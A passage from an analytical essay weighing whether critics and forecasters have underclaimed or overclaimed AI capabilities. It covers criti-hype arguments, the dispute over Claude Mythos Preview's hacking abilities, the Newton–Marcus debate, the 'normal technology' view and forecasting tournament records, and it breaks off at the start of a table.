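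*Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype* makes the same charge against an open letter warning of AI's dangers and the newspapers that spread it. The essay accepts that AI is dangerous, but mostly for different reasons than the letter gives, such as surveillance and data theft. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel later made a related complaint, arguing in 2024 that scholars who publicly deplore the harms of technology often study whatever is new and hyped, even when hardly anyone uses it yet, and neglect technologies that are already hurting people.

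That advice is sensible, but it no longer counts against studying language models, because they are now very widely used. More basically, the accusation of criti-hype applies only if the company's claim is exaggerated, which a critic has to show separately. A doctor who warns about a drug's side effects also implies that the drug is powerful, but the warning is advertising only if the drug does nothing.

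Bender and Hanna make the accusation most forcefully against people who fear that AI could destroy humanity. Their 2023 Scientific American essay, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, criticises a statement in which hundreds of industry leaders compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The essay argues that such warnings make the companies' products seem immensely powerful and direct regulators towards imaginary scenarios, while people face wrongful arrest, wage theft by automated management, and discrimination in housing and health care. Horgan, in *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, compares the companies to mobsters running a protection racket, because they frighten people and then offer to keep them safe.

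*The AI Con* opens with the example of Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader of the US Senate, who began a forum on AI in late 2023 by asking those present for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI will kill everyone or cause a similar disaster. The answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna say that these figures come from fantasy, not data. The wide range suggests that the participants had no shared method for producing a number, which is a reason to distrust all of the estimates, including the zero.

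The claim that this talk diverts attention from present harms is causal, and the evidence offered for it is thin. Supporting it would require showing that lawmakers who worried about extinction did less about, say, facial recognition than they otherwise would have. The essay describes executives making "toothless" voluntary commitments at the White House, but does not identify a protection against present harms that officials dropped as a result. Schumer's message after the forum mentioned "both immediate and long-term risks". The worry is reasonable because attention is limited, but it remains a hypothesis.

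A thread Bender posted in November 2023 contains both the strongest and weakest parts of this position. Reuters had reported that OpenAI researchers warned their board about a discovery called Q* that they thought could threaten humanity. The report relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not verify the system's capabilities. Bender was right to object that this was very little evidence for such an alarming story.

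Bender also ridiculed the supposed breakthrough, a model that could solve mathematical problems at the level of a schoolchild. She wrote that a solar-powered calculator can do that too, and more reliably. But the researchers were excited because a general system appeared to be learning mathematics, which a calculator cannot do. Twenty months later, general-purpose models earned gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Bender's criticism of the reporting still holds, but her dismissal of the result is now a good example of underclaiming.

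In January 2026, Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* reported that she was still more concerned with immediate risks than with any threat to humanity as a whole.

### What Bowman concedes and where he disagrees

Bowman accepts much of this. He wrote that overclaiming can encourage people to deploy language systems recklessly "in high-stakes settings where they can do significant harm", which is close to what Raji and colleagues argued soon afterwards. As an example of overclaiming in research, he cited a prominent 2018 paper claiming that machine translation had reached human parity. Several later studies showed that the result was far from what most people would expect of a human-level translator. He thanked Raji for conversations that shaped his paper, and recommended work on benchmarks that she had written with Bender, Hanna and others.

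The two sides are partly discussing claims made by different people. Bowman believes that peer review already significantly restrains overclaiming in research, and that reviewers should apply the same standards to negative claims. Bender and Hanna mainly write about salespeople, executives and journalists, whose statements no reviewer sees. Researchers could easily be understating what models can do while companies exaggerate it, and a hospital manager who hears only from the companies would still buy too much.

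Bowman and Bender disagree much more sharply about catastrophe, which Bowman thought likely enough to prepare for. In her thread, Bender calls the idea that text generators are about to become conscious and turn on humanity "unscientific nonsense", and puts the burden of proof on anyone who makes extraordinary claims. She attacks a stronger claim than the one Bowman defends, since none of his scenarios requires a conscious machine. Her burden of proof is right for claims that a machine already understands or reasons, but it works less well for precautions, which have to be taken before the danger is proven.

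Bender and Hanna urge people to refuse AI products and to mock them, which they call "ridicule as praxis". Bender told GeekWire that laughing at ridiculous claims feels empowering and helps people get used to rejecting them. That may be good advice for someone whose employer is forcing a bad chatbot on them. It is riskier with an audience that already finds the product useful, for the reasons Bowman gave about credibility.

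Neither side has measured which error does more harm. The hype critics' case is much better documented, because the victims of misplaced trust often have names and court records, while understatement does harm mostly by leaving people unprepared. This does not show that hype does the greater harm, since poor preparation becomes visible only after something goes wrong, and even then understatement may not be the cause.

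### Accusations of hype about Claude Mythos Preview

If company warnings are a form of marketing, the launch of Claude Mythos Preview should be one of the best examples. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and declined to release it to the public, saying attackers could misuse it. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had found and exploited "zero-day" flaws, which a program's makers do not yet know about, in every major operating system and web browser. Fox reports in *5 Takes on Mythos* that about 50 trusted organisations received access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software before attackers found the flaws.

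Many people suspected Anthropic of exaggerating. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, bet that the model was probably not as bad as Anthropic suggested, and quoted a friend in cybersecurity who said that it "smells overhyped". The friend complained that Anthropic announced a powerful model but would not let outsiders evaluate it. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* made the more specific accusation that Anthropic's publicity mentioned thousands of vulnerabilities, while its 244-page technical document gave no such count, no breakdown by severity and no rate of false alarms.

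The security expert Bruce Schneier focused on motive. Security Point Break's *Bruce Schneier pushes back on Claude Mythos cyber hype* (2026) reports his argument that withholding the model won Anthropic enormous media coverage, and that OpenAI soon announced a frightening unreleased model of its own. Schneier did not deny that models had improved, but he doubted that Mythos's abilities were unique, because the security firm AISLE had reproduced similar findings with older and cheaper public models. He also thought defenders still had the advantage.

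A suspicious motive is a reason to discount a warning, but it cannot show that the warning is false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 40% chance that a model is dangerous. If the company is twice as likely to announce a danger when it is real as when it is not, the announcement should raise the reader's estimate to about 57%. If the company would make the same announcement either way, because publicity is profitable, the estimate should stay at 40%. It should fall only if the company is more likely to warn about a harmless model than about a dangerous one.

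Anthropic's behaviour is compatible with several motives. Keeping a product off the market normally means losing sales, which makes the warning more persuasive than a press release. But two months later Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). A company might do this because it was sincerely worried and had since built adequate safeguards, or because it had wanted attention. We can find out what the model could do without knowing which motive Anthropic had.

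### Testing the claims about Mythos

The British government's AI Security Institute published its own tests of Mythos in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, so the complaint that outsiders could not evaluate the model was only partly true. The institute called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. It found continued improvement on short hacking puzzles and significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

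In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed all the public evidence it could find. Its report, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), separates two abilities that an attacker needs and that much of the argument had treated as one. The first is finding a flaw, such as a line of code that could let someone corrupt a computer's memory. The second is exploiting that flaw, which means working out the exact input that crashes the program or lets an attacker take it over.

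To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap slightly, but Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was clearly a large advance and much better than GPT-5.5 at exploitation.

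Some sceptics had reached the opposite conclusion by making a mistake like the one Bowman found in research papers. Evaluators had run some of the tests on an early version of Mythos, which was very close to GPT-5.5, rather than on the stronger version that Anthropic's partners received in April. Other comparisons used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum, so the difference between them could not appear.

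Despite the advance, Mythos Preview still failed most of its attempts at complete attacks on two tests. Anthropic reported that it succeeded 29.2% of the time on a test developed by the company Irregular, compared with 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. On one of the AI Security Institute's simulated networks, Mythos completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, while every other model had failed all ten.

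The evidence about finding flaws is less clear. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. More searching could explain part of this increase, which otherwise looks like strong support for Anthropic. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models, and companies that search much harder will find more flaws even if the model is no better than the last one.

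The best test of the difference came from curl, a widely used code library whose maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos found one minor vulnerability there and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it found problems at a more advanced level than earlier tools. Mozilla, however, rated Mythos as highly as elite security researchers, although the model had not discovered any new kinds of flaw. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was very good at finding flaws, as earlier models had been, and that its main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws were serious.

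This supports Schneier's point that the abilities were not all unique. But if cheap public models can already find serious flaws, attackers can use them, and keeping Mythos private does little to stop that. 80,000 Hours' *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* makes this argument and also answers critics who pointed out that no disaster had followed. Safeguards may have worked, criminals may be slow to change their methods, and successful break-ins may still be secret. The absence of disaster is therefore weak evidence of exaggeration, though a claim of immediate danger would become harder to defend if more months passed without one.

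By November, critics were complaining instead that few of the flaws found by AI were being fixed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports a review by the security firm VulnCheck of Anthropic's public ledger of these flaws. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% of the total had a recorded fix.

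The ledger provides some of the public record that the "thousands" were earlier criticized for lacking, although a reported flaw is not necessarily a confirmed one. VulnCheck's figures are grounds for serious criticism of Project Glasswing, whose purpose was to make software safer, but they are not evidence that Mythos is weak. If most of the reports are genuine, the model has found flaws much faster than people can repair them, and the many unrepaired flaws are a danger.

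VulnCheck has also tracked how many of the newly discovered flaws attackers exploit. According to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026), researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 flaws by mid-November. VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI but found that the share exploited by attackers had stayed near 1.4%. Because the total doubled, the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled too. The problem has grown, but it is still far from the collapse of cybersecurity that the most alarmed commentators feared in April.

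On 1 December, the AI Security Institute published results for two newer OpenAI models in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). Both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The network was hardened and contained no planted way in, so the models had to do original security research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

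The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The results also don't prove that Anthropic described Mythos accurately in April, since they concern another company's models. But only eight months earlier, Mythos had been the first model to beat the institute's small and weakly defended network. Schneier was right that Anthropic would not be the only company with these abilities, but a company that put off its repairs for that reason had very little time left to make them.

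## Sceptics who accept the progress but dispute what follows from it

Schneier agreed that models had become better at hacking but doubted Anthropic's account of what this meant. Many sceptics of AI in general similarly accept that models have improved quickly, but disagree with enthusiasts about how long the improvement will last or how much it will change society. This view isn't underclaiming in Bowman's sense, which concerns what AI systems can do now. But people can easily mistake it for underclaiming, and several critics accused the journalist Casey Newton of doing so in December 2024.

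### Casey Newton's two camps

In Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* (2024), Newton divided critics of AI into those who believe "AI is fake and sucks" and those who believe "AI is real and dangerous". He associated the first view with outsiders who write newsletters and social media posts, and the second with people who build or study AI, many of whom he had just met at a conference in Berkeley.

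Newton took the second view. He noted that ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users and that technology companies planned to spend $250 billion on infrastructure the following year. This is better evidence of demand and confidence than of capability. He thought his most persuasive evidence was a list of things AI had done in 2024, such as reproducing the lost voice of a patient with the nerve disease ALS.

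Newton's main target was Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University. Marcus had published prompts that earlier GPT models got wrong, and GPT-4 later answered them all correctly. Marcus told Newton that developers often train new models on the exact examples he publishes, and that the models still fail on slight variations of them. Anyone could check this by testing a new model on fresh variations of the old prompts.

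Newton wanted sceptics to accept that AI was already more capable than they admitted, and to spend some time planning for it to keep improving. This is Bowman's preparation argument, addressed to the general public. But Newton conceded that Marcus "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly", and complained that Marcus's arguments were useful to people who do. They may be, but that doesn't make Marcus responsible for what those people say.

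### What Marcus had claimed

Marcus replied within days. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, he wrote that language models were "wildly overrated" and already dangerous. A model that gets facts wrong can still produce propaganda or discriminate against job applicants. He also expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches people at most intellectual work, to arrive eventually but not soon.

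Marcus agreed with Newton about preparation. He wrote that even a 5% chance that he was wrong about the technology would be reason to start preparing immediately, partly because global treaties tend to take a decade. If preparing would prevent all of the harm, this implies that he considers being caught unprepared at least 20 times as bad as preparing unnecessarily. A government that followed his advice would prepare even if it believed his forecasts, which is the opposite of what Bowman feared. But an official who read only Marcus's claim that AI was "wildly overhyped" might never learn about this advice.

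In a second reply, *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, Marcus wrote that sceptics had never denied all progress, but had argued that gains had become smaller since 2022. As evidence, he cited Google's Gemini 2, which scored 35.1 on the LiveBench benchmark, compared with 34.3 for Gemini 1.5.

Shrinking gains on one measure can produce growing gains on another. Suppose a model makes a mistake on 1% of the steps in a task, its successor on 0.5%, and the next model on 0.25%. The second gain in accuracy is half the size of the first. But the number of steps a model has an even chance of completing without a mistake rises from 69 to 138 to 277, so the second gain in the number of steps is twice the size of the first.

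Progress may have sped up. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams cites METR's measurements of the time horizon at which models succeed on certain software tasks 50% of the time. That horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every three to four months since 2024.

Those measurements count against Marcus's speculation that progress might slow down for five years after 2023. They don't refute his narrower claim that developers cannot reach AGI just by adding data and computing power, because developers have also begun to train models by rewarding answers that a program can check. He had allowed for improvements of that kind, which makes the narrower claim hard to test, since he can attribute almost any advance to something other than scale.

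Marcus also wrote in 2024 that nobody had robustly solved the weaknesses he had found in GPT-3, including mathematical, physical and psychological reasoning. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is strong evidence that his claim no longer holds for mathematics, but we can infer little from it about physical or psychological reasoning.

### Why critics rejected the division

The writer Edward Ongweso Jr., whom Marcus quotes at length, called Newton's two camps a false dichotomy. He objected that deciding that AI is "real" does not explain why employers introduce it, what the huge investment pays for or whom the technology harms.

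The media scholar Dave Karpf admitted that he had probably said something like "AI is fake and it sucks" while making fun of a billionaire, but he explained in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate* that this was not his serious view. He accepted that GPT-4 was much more capable than GPT-3, and considered generative AI dangerous because institutions rely on it where it does not work as advertised.

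Karpf's example is ShotSpotter, a system of microphones that is supposed to tell police where someone has fired a gun. In 2012, the public debate was largely about privacy, a concern that mattered if the system worked. In 2024, after police departments had spent millions on it, an audit found that it wasted New York officers' time. People had argued about its ethics before finding out whether it worked, as Raji and colleagues would have predicted.

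Karpf's suspicion would be wrong about a particular product if independent tests found that the product performed as advertised where people rely on it. The British tests of Mythos partly met this standard, since they confirmed a real advance in hacking, but only on simulated networks. Tests like these can't settle whether AI could replace a lawyer.

Karpf also suggested judging a failed prediction more harshly when the person who made it has more power, so that the head of an AI company gets less leeway than an academic critic. This is a sensible way to assign blame, but a government that wants to know what AI will do next year needs to correct for both kinds of error, whoever made them.

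Paris Marx also rejected the two camps but came closer to the attitude Newton was describing. In *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences*, published in Disconnect, Marx wrote that AI can be both bad and dangerous, called AGI "little more than a sci-fi dream", and saw "ample reason" to think people were exaggerating what AI could do. A system that did most intellectual work as well as people would refute the statement about AGI, but none existed in 2024. Marx did not describe any weaker result that would make AGI more plausible, so it's hard to tell how far models would have to advance before the dismissal became unreasonable.

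Newton answered his critics in Platformer's *What I learned from the “AI is fake and sucks” debate*. According to Karpf, Newton still considered his framing fair.

### Riley's nine groups

Benjamin Riley, who writes about AI in education, proposed a more detailed classification in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* (2024). He lists eight groups and puts Marcus in a category of his own. Riley doesn't discuss what would count against each view, but his descriptions suggest the answers in the last column.

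| Group | Example | Main belief or concern | Would more capable models count against it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive scientists | Melanie Mitchell | Models are good at matching patterns but weak at reasoning and abstraction | Yes |
| Neuroscientists and linguists | Ev Fedorenko | Models reproduce language well without necessarily understanding it | Partly |
| Critics of AI art and writing | Ted Chiang | People express something essentially human through art | No |
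| Education sceptics | Audrey Watters | Students will use AI to avoid thinking | No |
| Gebru's research institute and its allies | Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender | Powerful companies use AI in ways that oppress people | No |
| "Neo-Luddites" | Ed Zitron | Generative AI harms workers and is a bad business | Partly |
| The "Princeton School" | Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor | AI is powerful but will not kill everyone | Partly |
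| Technical sceptics | Simon Willison | People should understand how AI works and where it fails | No |
| Gary Marcus | Himself | Several of the above | Partly |

Riley asks whether the members of each of the first eight groups believe that AI is fake or that it sucks. He answers "Kind of" for the neo-Luddites and no for everyone else. When he pressed Newton to name sceptics other than Marcus, Newton offered only Zitron and the blog Pivot to AI, both from the neo-Luddite group. Willison (2024) thought that he fitted Riley's description of the technical sceptics.

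Better models would make some of these concerns more serious. Students are more tempted to cheat with a chatbot that writes perfect essays than with one that writes bad ones, so a teacher who worries about cheating has no motive to play down what chatbots can do.

Riley describes what people generally believe, but someone with a moderate general view can still underclaim. He says Bender's group does not think AI is fake, yet a year earlier Bender had compared OpenAI's progress in mathematics unfavourably with a pocket calculator. Riley also counts himself a sceptic and Marcus a friend. His list of groups doesn't show how many readers each one reaches.

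The popular writer Ed Zitron fits Newton's description well. Pixel Envy's *Ed Zitron Is Not an A.I. Skeptic* quotes Kelsey Piper's complaint that he doubts whether AI has any uses, whether its revenue is real and whether the planned data centres will ever exist. Some of these are reasonable business questions, but the claim that AI has no uses is underclaiming, and the evidence against it was already overwhelming.

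The same two camps reappear in *Yes, you should panic about AI* (November 2026), where Bregman asks whether people who see AI as a hoax or people who think the world is heading for catastrophe have the better record of predictions. Most of Riley's sceptics belong to neither camp.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists associated with Princeton University, hold the most detailed position between these extremes. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy and society, but over decades. They reject the idea that AI is a new species that may soon escape human control.

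These sceptics argue that a more capable model affects society only after people have built products with it, adopted them and reorganised their work. Narayanan presented these stages in slides for a World Bank conference. The legal example below extends one from Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship.

| Stage | Legal example | How to measure progress | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | A developer trains a better language model | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
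| Innovation | A company builds a legal research tool with it | Experiments on how much the tool helps | A model that can do a task may not do it reliably |
| Early adoption | Lawyers begin to use the tool | Surveys | People have to learn how to use it safely |
| Adaptation | Firms reorganise and courts change their rules | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and customs change slowly |

Turning a model into a product is difficult because success on a test differs from success at work. A model may pass the bar exam, but Narayanan points out in his slides that lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. According to Prospect, Narayanan and Kapoor also studied hospital tools that predict conditions such as sepsis and often fail in real use. Self-driving cars took decades partly because developers had to put them on roads to learn about unusual situations, but could not put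 many on roads until they were safe.

Many people may also use AI for only a little of their work. The slides give an early estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They put the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, assuming that AI saved about a quarter of the time in which people used it. These figures are now old, and by September 2026 OpenAI was reporting 1.2 billion weekly users across its products, four times the figure Newton had given for ChatGPT. But a count of users doesn't measure how much of their work has changed.

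Adaptation takes longest because many people have to change together. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they also redesigned their factories. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the drawbacks.

Suppose the four stages in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, starting with invention, take 1, 2, 5 and 12 years. If AI made invention ten times faster, the total would fall from 20 years to 19.1. If better models also halved the three later stages, the total would fall to 9.6 years. The argument therefore depends on whether a more capable AI can remove the obstacles to its own use, for example by learning a firm's procedures without help. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that it mostly cannot, because the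 obstacles lie in institutions.

One of their own examples suggests that some obstacles can disappear quickly. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, hardly anyone was using them. GPT-5 then chose automatically between kinds of model, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically. OpenAI achieved this by improving the product rather than the model's capabilities, but the change still meant that users no longer had to learn which model to choose.

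### What would count against the normal technology view

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that neither disappointment with GPT-5 nor a breakthrough the next day should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view. By this standard, even the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is not evidence against their view. They call their main claim very weak and say that many readers find it almost tautological.

But Narayanan and Kapoor do make predictions about effects. If AI transformed several large industries within a few years, they would be wrong about the speed of change. They have also predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The most famous results of 2026 were in mathematics and hacking, so they test neither prediction. A fair test would also be hard to arrange, because Narayanan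 and Kapoor expect people to use AI as well, so beating unaided forecasters would not be enough.

Cybersecurity is a harder case for these sceptics, because the surge in software flaws found with AI didn't require every company to reorganise first. Criminals can also ignore the laws and safety rules that slow hospitals. But the low rate at which flaws have been repaired under Project Glasswing fits their account well. Slow adaptation can be dangerous when attackers adapt faster than defenders.

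A government that accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast would still have a lot to prepare for, but they recommend different preparations from people who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. They recommend resilience, which includes a free press, fair labour markets and institutions that can react to surprises. They note that chatbot companions and "AI psychosis" surprised most observers, while AI did not manipulate elections in the way many had predicted. They oppose keeping AI in a few hands because this would concentrate power and make any eventual shock more sudden.

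Their position on self-improvement has shifted. In September 2025, they wrote that their argument would hold even if AI began to improve its own design, which they thought researchers were nowhere near achieving. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a lecture to machine learning researchers in Seoul in July 2026, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement (AI repeatedly building better AI). He took the possibility seriously but said he was not very worried about it, because no laboratory result would suddenly put everyone out of work.

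That exception matters because of evidence published later in the year. According to Dan Williams, METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the current acceleration. This counts against the statement that researchers were nowhere near self-improvement, but it does not show that hospitals or courts will change any faster.

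Some critics think Narayanan and Kapoor are underclaiming. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts many of their points about benchmarks and slow adoption but accuses them of understating AI's impact while denying that they do so. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, makes a better case against the name "normal technology". It cites an interview in which Narayanan imagined systems that chief executives could hand most of their big decisions to, and asks how anyone could call this normal. Watters, one of Riley's education sceptics, attacked the word "normal" from the opposite side in a November 2026 talk, *Refusing "Normal Technology"*.

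Narayanan and Kapoor have the same problem with "normal technology" that Bender has with "stochastic parrot", because people respond to the ordinary meaning of the phrase. Narayanan told an audience in Seoul, "We're not AI skeptics", and said that AI could matter as much as the industrial revolution. A minister who knows only the title "AI as Normal Technology" would expect AI to matter much less. Narayanan and Kapoor have said that "AI as Technology" would be a better title in an ideal world, but that it would not have made clear what they were arguing against.

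### Melanie Mitchell on uneven ability

Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute, is more doubtful about the models themselves. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), she acknowledges their "astounding" progress, including gold medals in mathematics and help with drug design, but objects that they fail unpredictably. A person who can solve very hard problems can nearly always solve similar easy ones, but a model that solves the hard problems may fail at the easy ones.

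In one of her examples, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis, and their size is irrelevant. Researchers at Apple found that adding details like this to simple problems made several models perform much worse.

An average score can hide this kind of unevenness. Suppose a job requires ten different skills, and model A succeeds 90% of the time at each. Model B always succeeds at nine and always fails at the tenth. Both average 90%, but A would complete the whole job 35% of the time and B never would. If the job didn't require the tenth skill, B would always succeed and A would succeed 39% of the time. Employers therefore need to know which skills a model fails at, as well as its average score.

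Mitchell gives several other reasons for distrusting benchmarks. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems from before its training ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, which suggests that it had seen the earlier answers. A network that classified skin lesions had learned to rely partly on the presence of a ruler, because doctors tend to photograph malignant lesions next to one. People who write exams for humans also assume that the candidate has not memorised much of the internet.

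These are good reasons to test models more carefully, but most of the examples were old by June 2026. The skin lesion paper is from 2018, and GPT-4 came out in 2023. Mitchell also doesn't name the models that failed on the kiwi problems, the kind of omission Bowman had complained about in research papers. Even a sceptic who describes recent progress fairly can underclaim by using old examples and leaving models unnamed.

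Mitchell's view would become much less plausible if new models did as well on reworded problems as on the originals, and if success at hard tasks reliably predicted success at easier ones. A spectacular success at one task isn't enough, because unevenness is the gap between a model's best and worst results. The Riemann proof resolves her doubt about memorised answers, but only for mathematics.

Mitchell also doubts that people can infer the future of a job from a model's performance on separate tasks. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would obviously outperform them within five years. Ten years later, radiologists are in short supply. Mitchell treats this as a warning against predictions based on benchmarks. In his slides, Narayanan suggests instead that radiologists have kept their jobs even though nobody has identified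 an ability at which they outperform AI. If so, Hinton may have been roughly right about what AI would be able to do, but wrong to conclude that radiologists would no longer be needed.

Mitchell reports a more recent prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in January 2026 that models might be 6 to 12 months away from doing everything software engineers do. If companies could hand the whole job to models by January 2027, Mitchell's distinction between tasks and jobs would be much weaker.

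### Dan Williams on speed and direction

Dan Williams calls his own position "responsible AI scepticism" and includes Narayanan among its supporters. Responsible sceptics do not call models stochastic parrots, deny abilities the models have or are clearly about to acquire, or confidently predict that deep learning will "hit a wall". They also do not assume that human minds have some mysterious quality that no machine could reproduce. This definition rules out underclaiming, so the label is useful only if people who adopt it keep checking what current models can do.

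Williams doubts three connected predictions: that AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world almost immediately. One of his reasons is that events this large are extremely rare, so people should demand strong evidence before expecting one. But a low starting estimate has to rise as supporting evidence arrives. Someone who starts at 1% and then sees evidence that is 20 times as likely if the predictions are true as if they are false should end up at about 17%.

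Williams concludes that the best sceptical arguments concern speed and scale. On these arguments, self-improvement may be slower than enthusiasts expect, and superintelligence may be less powerful and have more gradual effects, but the direction of change is the same. He adds that none of these arguments is decisive, so sceptics must accept that the enthusiasts could be right, and that possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

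A long halt in progress would be evidence against the direction he accepts, but there has been none. METR's evidence of acceleration weakens the case for his scepticism about speed, although it comes from benchmarks at one company. He would have to give up much more of that scepticism if AI caused unprecedented economic growth.

His conclusion does not describe every serious sceptic. Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, so they reject one of the predicted outcomes as well as the timetable. They also warn against treating their view as a slower version of the enthusiasts' forecast, because the two sides have different theories of how technology changes society. If their own theory is wrong, they expect it to be wrong "wholesale".

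Still, Williams is right that agreement about direction can matter more than disagreement about speed. Going from one-day tasks to tasks of one working month (21 days) would take between four and five doublings of a model's time horizon. That would take about 15 months at the faster rate he cites, and about two and a half years at the older rate. Even if each doubling took two years, it would take just under nine years, less than the decade that Marcus allows for a global treaty.

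## Whether predictions about AI have erred high or low

How long governments have to prepare depends on how fast AI improves, and many people have made forecasts about this with specific dates. Williams writes that the record on capabilities seems to favour the enthusiasts over many of their critics. One of his examples is Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for AI up to 2026, which has held up surprisingly well. But many people write scenarios, and readers remember the ones that came true. Tournaments and surveys are a better test because the organisers choose the questions and collect everyone's answers before anyone knows the results.

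### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to estimate threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in these fields, and others were superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events. So far, 38 of the 172 questions have an answer. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group assigned to four results in AI.

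| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The table may show one large mistake four times, because anyone who expected AI in general to improve slowly would get all four questions wrong. Treating the questions as independent therefore exaggerates the error. On that assumption, the superforecasters would have given all four results together a chance of about 1 in 32,000, and the experts about 1 in 500.

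The same people were too optimistic about green technology. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. So general pessimism about technology does not explain their low forecasts for AI.

Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extends the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate than the individual forecasts, but still no better than the rule.

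The tournament cannot settle the dispute about catastrophe, because people who forecast the short-term questions well were neither more nor less worried about long-term risks than people who forecast them badly.

### Earlier forecasts

An earlier set of forecasts shows that the direction of error can depend on the kind of question. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 69 questions from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions. For each question, F is the probability the crowd gave to the actual result or anything lower. If the crowd gave a 90% chance to a score of 75 or less, and the best model scored 75, then F = 0.9. If the crowd is unbiased, the values of F over many questions will be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it expects too little progress, they will bunch near 1.

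Prieto found no overall bias. But the crowd expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing hardware and the number of research papers. It also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, though that could be chance. Prieto warns that some questions were poor measures of AI progress, including one about supercomputers that people mostly use for other purposes.

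Experts have been both too optimistic and too cautious about AI capabilities. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked a 2016 survey in which AI experts estimated when machines would reach various milestones, and found that they had put six too early and six too late.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. By his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, and AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Many of the forecasts come from a monthly survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Todd joined in August 2025. The survey's panel includes 339 experts as well as superforecasters and members of the public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

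| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
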